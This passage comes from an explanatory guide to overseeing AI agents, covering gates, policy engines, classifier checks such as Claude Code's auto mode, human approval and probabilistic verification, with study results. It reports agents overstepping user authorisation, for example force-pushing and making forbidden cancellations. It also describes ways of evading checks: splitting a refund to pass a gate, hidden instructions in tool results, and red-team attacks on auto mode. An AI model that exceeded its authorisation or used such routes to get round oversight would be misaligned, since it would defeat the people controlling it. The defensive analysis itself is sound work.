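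The shop can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce. If the aim is to tell every customer about her refund, the gate could reject a new refund until the agent has sent the message about the previous one. A simpler option would be for `handle_refund` to send a standard message after each payment, so that sending it doesn't depend on the model.

Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate has the right facts. The gate can look up an order's price in the database, but whether an email contains private information depends on its meaning, which has to be judged by the fallible checks in the next section. Complicated rules are harder to analyse. Ray proves that no procedure can always tell whether a policy is trivial if its rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. Such a procedure does exist for a class of simpler rules whose counters only go up, which includes spending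 caps.

The general design is older than language models. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) proposed pairing a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers can trust. The simple controller takes over when the complex one is about to put the system in a state it can't recover from. Gating is easier in the refund shop than in an aircraft because rejecting a refund leaves the records unchanged and an employee can deal with it later, whereas an aircraft still needs something to fly it after a command is rejected.

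### An experiment with airline bookings

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested whether gates help an agent complete its tasks, and not only stay within the rules. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change or cancel bookings. The model reads the airline's policy in a document, but the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool, for instance, will cancel any reservation that exists, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o-mini, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

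The researchers wrote four gates, each a short piece of code that reads the proposed call and the booking records. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates. With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of runs, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). When they repeated the experiment with different random seeds and 15 runs per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points.

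Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked a call, as expected if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. This result is less certain because the researchers didn't repeat it and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the model's 250 runs, so even a much better model still attempted forbidden changes.

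The gates were far from equally good. To audit them, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with a correct solution to the task. A block was right if the correct solution also avoided that change. Precision is the share of blocks that were right:

| Gate | What it should block | Blocks | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify | 161 | 161 | 100% |
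| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | Mispricing free bags or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the gain. In a further test that started with these four gates and a fifth candidate, it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, even though all of its blocks were correct. That may be random variation, or the agent may have failed to find a permitted alternative after being blocked. The baggage gate was usually wrong, and because it is deterministic, it would repeat the same mistakes.

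The cancellation gate also helped in a task where the customer gives the agent misleading information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. All 16 runs with the gates succeeded, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate checked the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

Gates added little in two further tests. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already reject most forbidden calls, so gates mostly repeat existing checks. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with gates. The difference could be chance, although the researchers traced much of it to a bug that made a gate block corrected calls. On a separate benchmark of function calls, a gate that checked whether the requested function existed blocked nothing in 200 tasks. A shop that controls its own tools can therefore put the rule in the tool, as `issue_refund` does with the price limit.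 It needs a gate when someone else supplies the tool, or when a limit covers several tools.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. On eight tasks chosen for this kind of failure, the gain was 30 points, which shows how much it depends on the choice of tasks. They also didn't test whether firmer instructions would have produced some of the gain, or how much of the gain came from the reasons the gates returned to the model.

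### Policy languages and rules with memory

Developers can write a handful of gates as ordinary code, but with dozens of rules they may prefer a policy language, in which they write each rule separately and a shared program, the policy engine, applies them all. Three examples are AgentSpec, Progent and Cedar. Each AgentSpec rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. Progent rules limit which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Rules in Cedar, which Amazon developed for software in general, state who may do what to which resource.

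*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classifies all three as stateless, meaning they check each action without a record of earlier ones. A stateless engine can still enforce the shop's daily cap if the program looks up the total and supplies it with the call. Rules that depend on where data has been are harder for it to enforce. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a confidential inventory and to upload a public status report. It uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report's file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the second should be blocked because it would leak the inventory.

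Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, handles this in several steps:

1. It runs the proposed command on a disposable layer over the real files and holds back any network requests.
2. It records the command's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server.
3. It translates these into simple actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file".
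4. It checks each action against the policy and updates a sensitivity label for every file involved. Copying the inventory into the report makes the report sensitive.
5. If the policy allows everything, Tether applies the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Because Tether monitors what a command does, it can catch an upload hidden inside a script, which a rule about the command's text would miss. The policy language is part of Lean 4, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Sistla and colleagues used it to prove that seven properties of their 24-rule policy hold for runs of any length, including that secret data never reaches an outside server. The proofs assume that steps 2 and 3 capture everything that matters. In early tests against an agent instructed to get past Tether, 40% of attacks succeeded, some through gaps such as a missed type of file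 link, but none succeeded after two rounds of fixes.

On recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Fifty of the 74 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, so a company might want some of them blocked. Another 17 came from broad searches that also opened secret files. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode was given Tether's policy in writing, it caught 89.2% and stopped 3.5%.

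The perfect score covers only attacks in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, for example, though they show that Tether could block many of these outright. In a further analysis, more than a fifth of the trajectories on each benchmark depended on the meaning of some content, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent was allowed to change. No system of this kind can recognise these cases. The researchers also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

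Blocking even a small share of harmless runs matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack and Tether wrongly stops 4.7% of the rest, it stops about 47 harmless runs for each attack it catches.

### Checking the plan before anything runs

A gate checks one call at a time, so it can let an agent start a task and then block a call needed to finish it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole plan in advance. People first turn the policy into formal rules, starting from a model's draft. For each request, a model then writes a plan as a graph of steps, tool calls and conditions. A program called Dafny tries to prove that every tool call gets valid arguments, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.

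For example, an airline may cancel a reservation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and hasn't flown any part of the trip. A model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, checks the booking time and cancels. Dafny can't prove that this plan obeys the second condition, so before any tool runs, Soteria returns the error to the model, which adds the missing check. If the model still has no fully verified plan after eight retries, Soteria uses the plan for which Dafny proved the most.

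The agent then carries out the task with the plan as a guide, and a gate checks every call in case the agent departs from the plan. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can look up which steps remain. He et al. tested this with four models on 207 tasks from two benchmarks, τ²-bench (airline and retail tasks) and Toolathlon (file and document tasks). The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with the number of violations in brackets. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

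| Tasks | No checks | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% (11) | 56.0% (7) | 88.0% (0) |
| Retail | 46.5% (17) | 37.7% (13) | 90.4% (0) |
| Files and documents | 11.6% (34) | 9.3% (30) | 18.6% (0) |

Soteria had no violations with any of the models, but its gate blocks exactly what the researchers count as a violation, and they corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The lack of violations therefore shows that the gate worked as designed. The rise in success is more informative.

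Breaking down the airline results helps separate the effect of the plan from that of the gate. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan led to 13 violations and 44% success. Verifying the plan gave 10 violations and 46% success, building it from smaller verified pieces gave 12 and 50%, and adding the gate gave zero and 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash, most of the improvement again came with the gate, which raised success from 38% to 62%. For this purpose, a team with limited time should probably build the gate first.

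Plans help with rules about what the agent must do later, which a gate can't enforce alone. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks that every path to a successful end of the plan includes that step, and checks again when the task ends. The agent must therefore read the file back before the task counts as finished, which code can check.

The extra safety had drawbacks. On airline tasks, Opus cost about 80 cents per task with Soteria and 32 cents without any checks, partly because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the file and document tasks, Opus cost less with Soteria, at 43 cents per task compared with 97 cents without checks, but it also completed fewer tasks. It completed 18.6% with Soteria, compared with 30.2% without checks when tasks completed with violations are counted.

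### How fixed rules fail

A gate applies its rule the same way every time, even if the rule is wrong. The refund gate above has a gap of this kind. Suppose the model wants to refund the lamp's full price of $80. The gate rejects the call because an employee must release anything above $50. The model then requests $50 and, after that, $30. Each amount is small enough, the monthly total is $80, and the refunds don't exceed the lamp's price, so both calls pass without an employee seeing either. The rule should have counted earlier refunds on the same order:

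```
if order.refunded + call.amount > 50:
    return reject("An employee must release this refund.")
```

Translating written policies into formal rules is a common source of such mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which models translated descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Models have improved, and He and colleagues needed only a few hours to draft and check the rules for each benchmark, but still found errors afterwards. The person who wrote the policy can help by reviewing the code's decisions on concrete cases, since a wrong refund may be easier for her to spot than a wrong formula.

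A correct rule also fails if the agent can produce the same effect another way. Railway had protected deletions made on its website but not those requested by a program. Testers should try to produce the forbidden result in several ways and check the records afterwards. Ariel Assaraf, whose company sells monitoring software, describes such tests in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. They include disguised commands and attempts spread over several steps. A test passes only if nothing outside changed and the log records what the agent tried.

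#### Out-of-date records

Rules that depend on recorded data can fail when the data changes between the check and the action. Suppose the shop has refunded $970 today and two customers each ask for $30 at the same moment. Without a lock, two copies of the program could both read $970, calculate a new total of $1,000 and allow the payment. The shop would have refunded $1,030, although each check was correct for the figure it used. In `handle_refund`, the lock makes the second call wait until the first has updated the total, so the gate rejects the second refund.

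The lock works only if the gate reads the current total. Many companies keep copies of their database to spread the load, and a copy can be several seconds behind. Information in the model's context can be even older. An employee may have refunded the order since the agent read it an hour ago, so the gate has to read the order again instead of using the amount in the model's context.

#### A gate that crashes

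Developers also have to decide what happens when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, which engineers call failing open, so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block valid work. This was reasonable in an experiment with simulated bookings, but in the shop, any input that crashed the gate would bypass it. In `handle_refund`, a crash in the gate stops the program before it reaches the payment, so the refund fails closed.

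Failing closed also has risks. Meiklejohn built a check that rejected any code upload while the project contained unsaved changes. Every upload also regenerated a proof file, which counted as an unsaved change, so the check blocked everyone's uploads, including those of the person who needed to repair it. The shop could make refunds and address changes fail closed but let `draft_reply` fail open, because an employee can still discard a bad draft. It also needs a way for an authorised employee to repair or bypass a broken gate, using credentials that the agent doesn't have.

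#### An agent that can't finish

A gate can work perfectly and still leave the customer without help. In one airline task, the gates repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a more extreme result from a study of agents that handle customers' transactions. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other ways to act unsafely.

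That seems to conflict with the airline experiment, in which gates raised success. The outcome probably depends on whether a permitted route exists and whether the agent can find it. If a booking doesn't qualify for cancellation, the agent should refuse, and the gate's rejection points it towards doing so. A task that requires several permitted steps in a particular order gives the agent more chances to go wrong. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their survey's main findings as very low, since each rests on one or two studies.

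Developers can't predict from old logs alone how an agent will behave when a gate can block its tool calls. As Ray points out, blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so runs recorded without a gate may not show this behaviour. Developers have to run the agent with the gate in place and count both the tasks the agent finishes and the calls the gate blocks.

The shop can also limit the damage when the agent gets stuck. Each rejection should include a reason specific enough to act on and indicate when only an employee can approve the request. If the gate rejects two calls in a row for the same reason, the program can end the loop, save what the agent has found and pass the case to a person. The customer with the broken vase would then get a message that her refund needs approval, instead of waiting while the agent uses its remaining steps to request the same $35 refund.

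## Adding model-based checks and human approval

The employee who takes over the broken vase case has to decide whether the customer's story is believable, which the gate couldn't do. Several of the shop's rules need this kind of judgement. Suppose the agent may pay a partial refund only if the customer has agreed to it. If she writes "I suppose half is better than nothing", she may or may not have agreed, and no field in the order record shows which. Another rule forbids replies that contain private data about other people. Code can search a draft for strings that look like card numbers, but it won't detect that "your neighbour at number 12 complained too" reveals private information about the neighbour.

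The shop can put such questions to a person or to a model-based check, a second model that judges whether a proposed action should run. Both make mistakes, so the shop needs to know what kinds and how often.

### Misses and false blocks

A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Suppose a model scores each draft reply from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to reveal private data, and the program blocks any reply that scores at or above a threshold. A test on 20 harmful and 1,000 acceptable replies might give these results:

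| Threshold | Harmful replies let through | Miss rate | Acceptable replies blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 5% | 150 | 15% |
| 60 | 4 | 20% | 30 | 3% |
| 90 | 10 | 50% | 2 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 30 catches three more harmful replies but also blocks 120 more acceptable ones, because the scores of the two groups overlap. If letting one harmful reply through does as much damage as blocking 50 acceptable ones, 30 is the best of these thresholds. If it does as much damage as blocking 20, the shop should choose a threshold of 60.

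Ray proves that for a single decision based on fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate. No threshold, combination of judges or other wrapper can beat that limit. A better model may get closer to it, but only new information can change it. If both error rates are too high, the shop should therefore review what information the check receives before adjusting the threshold again.

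To measure either rate, someone must also decide which actions were harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and rate 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The most relaxed reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less, but a team measuring its checks should have at least two people label the cases.

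### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it ran commands or changed files, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a model makes most of these decisions instead. An action can take one of three routes:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately. So do calls that match narrow rules the user has written, but auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
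2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material in the second stage, reasons about it and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program asks the user to step in.

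Anthropic measured the error rates after each stage:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The second stage removed most of the false blocks, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

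The figure for false blocks is fairly precise, though all the calls came from Anthropic's own employees. The 17% miss rate is less certain because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's history. Similarly, a customer of the shop who writes "do whatever it takes to sort this out" hasn't agreed to lose her account. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose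 benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and a tool result could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier performed worse on the overeager actions. This doesn't contradict Ray's theorem, because the theorem concerns the best possible use of the information, and what a model reads can mislead it. But leaving this material out also removes useful information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

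### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode and found a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). They wrote 128 requests for software operations work that made the user's aim clear but not the limits. A request might leave open which items the agent should change, how far the damage could spread or how risky the change was. They compared 253 changes with a reference answer about what the user had authorised.

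Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arises because the classifier never checks edits to files inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the changes. On cleanup tasks, when the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a file that recorded the system's state, and the miss rate reached 92.9%. But even among the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

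The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected actions from its employees' real sessions, whereas Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous about permission, which is where Anthropic had found its classifier weakest. Ji and colleagues say the two results reflect different workloads and do not contradict each other. Neither figure predicts the miss rate at another company, which depends on how often people there make vague requests and how much harm an agent can do by routes that skip the check.

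### Attacks on the check

Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with several tests, two of which used deliberate attacks.

In the first, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and others Apollo had withheld. In the second, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

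This second result is less informative about the check than it looks, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack without the classifier's help. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts against them succeeded on average. By contrast, an automatic reviewer lowered the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%. The second result is also limited because the ten attempts at each scenario repeat the same attack. If the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

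Willison (2026) responded that he would like more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attack success rates of 60% to 80% against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026). Each rate came from only five runs, and Rehberger warned against reading them as a general success rate. His results are compatible with zero in 720, because an attacker can keep looking for an approach that works, whereas a test uses a fixed set of attacks.

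### Showing the check what a command does

A command's text may reveal little about its effects. `make clean`, for example, runs whatever instructions a project's own files list under "clean". In one project this might delete temporary files, and in another the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that gives the check information about what a command does when run. Like Tether, Caper runs each command without network access and where it can still discard the changes. It then writes a short report of which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read and which connections it attempted. Caper has a model compare this report with the user's request, whereas Tether applies fixed rules. If the model rejects the command, Caper undoes the changes and gives the agent the reason.

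The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They kept the approving model the same and varied what it received:

| Information given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
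| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approving model observed effects reduced both kinds of error, as Ray's theorem allows when information improves. Showing it predicted effects prevented slightly more harm, but it still blocked most of the harmless twins. A weaker approving model gained less from observed effects: its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

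Harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode, though Wu and colleagues ran it with other companies' models. They had also hidden the harm where a check on text couldn't find it, so a large gap between auto mode and Caper was likely. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from SABER, another team's benchmark, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper.

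The method works only for effects that the program can contain and undo. The shop can't pay a refund to find out what happens, but it can calculate the effects of a call from its records and give them to the check. A model that reads "this reply promises $80, and the shop has refunded $40" has an easier task than one that must find the mismatch in a long conversation. Caper could also miss a program that behaves well at first and causes harm in a later run. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to the check.

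### How well people catch dangerous commands

Auto mode replaces a person, so its error rates should be compared with a person's. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove they were careless, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

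The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The published totals allow a full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and a human reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

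Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

The study has other limits. Anthropic published it to support a product decision. The testers worked in a test environment with no code or customers of their own at risk, so they may have paid less attention than a developer would at work. However, they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have favoured the classifier, since it had done much worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. The 75-point gap is too large to dismiss,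 but it compares auto mode with people clicking through prompts, not with an expert reviewing an important change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

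People seem to read a request more closely when it describes the whole task and comes at a natural pause. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, but only 3% of prompts about single actions. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the 39% isn't the rate at which users catch dangerous plans.

### Independent studies of human approval

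*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reviewers decide better when they see more information. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

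Eighty volunteers each reviewed twelve requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
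| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference from the full log (7.9 percentage points) included zero. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the two fuller screens. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work, and reviewers may be less alert there.

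A person can also approve an action that an automatic check was right to flag. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven. In a second group, a model sent only ten actions to the person for a decision, including all seven that went too far, and people still approved 46% of the seven.

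A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but "ask" only postpones the decision, and they later approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control was not evidence that they were protected.

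Not every approval in this study was a mistake. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the extra help. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 working developers and surveyed 115. How closely the developers checked an action depended on its risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, gaps in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

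Turan simulated how fatigue could make more oversight less safe. In the simulation, the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on *n*, the number of requests so far, and *C*, the number she can handle before tiring:

```
catch(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

With *C* = 25, the simulated reviewer catches everything at first but only 20% after 65 requests. When she was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when she was sent only 64% of the actions, chosen by their risk scores. This pattern follows from the fatigue assumed in the simulation, and no people took part. Anthropic's testers suggest that real reviewers may be far less accurate than she is, even when fresh.

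### What a useful approval needs

Human approval helps only if the shop asks for it rarely. Fixed rules should settle the cases they can, and a model can then sort many of the rest. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this order. Code approves calls with a low risk score and blocks calls with a high one, and a judge model reviews those in between. If the judge is uncertain, another model-based step checks whether the call came from the user's intent or from hostile instructions. The shop could instead send these uncertain cases to an employee, along with refunds above $50.

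The request should show the exact effect, taken from the records and not from the agent's own account. For the lamp, the employee might see:

```
Pay $80 to the customer for order 1001 (lamp, price $80).
Delivered 34 days ago. Refunded so far: $0.
Customer's reason: "The shade was cracked when I opened the parcel."
Why this needs approval: refunds above $50.
The shop may be unable to recover the money.
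```

She also needs time to read it. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study took about twice as long with the two fuller screens as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 requests would take almost half an hour. She can't review them as carefully if the shop expects her to finish in five minutes.

The employee needs the authority to refuse, and refusing shouldn't be worse for her than approving. If her manager counts every refusal as a delay, she has a reason to approve doubtful refunds. She also needs choices other than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change an action's parameters before it runs. In the shop, this would let her reduce the refund to $40. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting the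 whole approach. Without that distinction, the agent may respond to a refused $80 refund by requesting $79.

Finally, the approval should cover only the call that the employee read:

```
function run_approved(call, approval):
    lock(approval, call.order_id)
    if approval.used or now() > approval.expires: reject
    if call != approval.call: reject
    if current_records(call.order_id) != approval.records: reject
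    approval.used = true
    run(call)
```

If the model changes the amount after she approves, the new call doesn't match the approved one and the program rejects it. If a colleague has refunded part of the order in the meantime, the records differ and she has to review the refund again. Each approval works only once, so the agent can't pay the same approved refund twice. `issue_refund` still applies its own limits, so an approved refund can't exceed the order's price.

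### Keeping probabilities instead of yes or no

A rule may depend on several uncertain judgements, and turning each one into yes or no can hide the total risk. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that wants to send an outside service some text based on two messages. The policy forbids this if either message contains confidential information about a certain company. A classifier puts the probability at 0.45 for the first message and 0.25 for the second. With a threshold of 0.50, both count as harmless and the text goes out. But the probability that at least one is confidential is higher:

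```
if the two are independent:           1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875
if their relationship is unknown:     at most 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70
```

Both results exceed 0.50, so a check on the total would block the call. Independence is a risky assumption, because messages about the same project are often both confidential or both harmless. The true probability could then be as low as 0.45. The second line gives the worst case, without assuming anything about how the messages are related.

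Solko-Breslin and colleagues extend this to whole runs. They write the policy as logical rules and record how each fact depends on earlier ones, for example when the agent copies a file that may be sensitive. A program calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster one that can overstate the worst case but, as they prove, never understates it. If the input probabilities are right and the bound is below the limit, the true probability is also below it.

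Those inputs have to come from tests. If a tool that removes private data made no errors in 100 independent trials, the shop could be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below about 3%. The proof assumes that attackers can't raise this rate, an assumption that fails if a customer can word a message to fool the tool.

Worst-case bounds can also be too cautious. If a reply draws on twenty messages and each has a 3% chance of containing private data, the upper bound is 60%. If the messages were independent, the probability would be about 46%, so a 50% limit applied to the bound would block a reply that the independent estimate would allow. The researchers report a better balance between safety and usefulness than earlier methods on benchmarks for agents that use terminals and other tools, but a shop with long conversations would have to measure how many acceptable replies the bound blocks.

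### Predicting violations

All of these checks judge an action that the agent has already proposed, and in some tasks that is too late to intervene. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen for another job. Nothing is wrong yet, but the risk grows the longer the robot stays away.

ProbGuard estimates this risk from earlier runs. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often one state followed another and turns the counts into probabilities. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", or 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the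 current one. For tasks that end, the probability of staying safe from state *s* is:

```
safe(s) = 0                                      if s is unsafe
safe(s) = 1                                      if the task has ended safely
safe(s) = sum over s' of P(s to s') × safe(s')   otherwise
```

In the shop, the unsafe outcome might be a run that ends after the agent has promised a refund but neither paid it nor corrected the message. Suppose that in past runs, after promising a refund, the agent paid it 85% of the time, stopped without paying 5% of the time and had the refund rejected 10% of the time. After a rejection, it sent the customer a correction 60% of the time and otherwise stopped. The probability of a safe ending is then 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 0.91. If the shop required at least 0.95, the program would step in as soon as the agent made the promise, for example by reminding it to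 pay or to correct its message.

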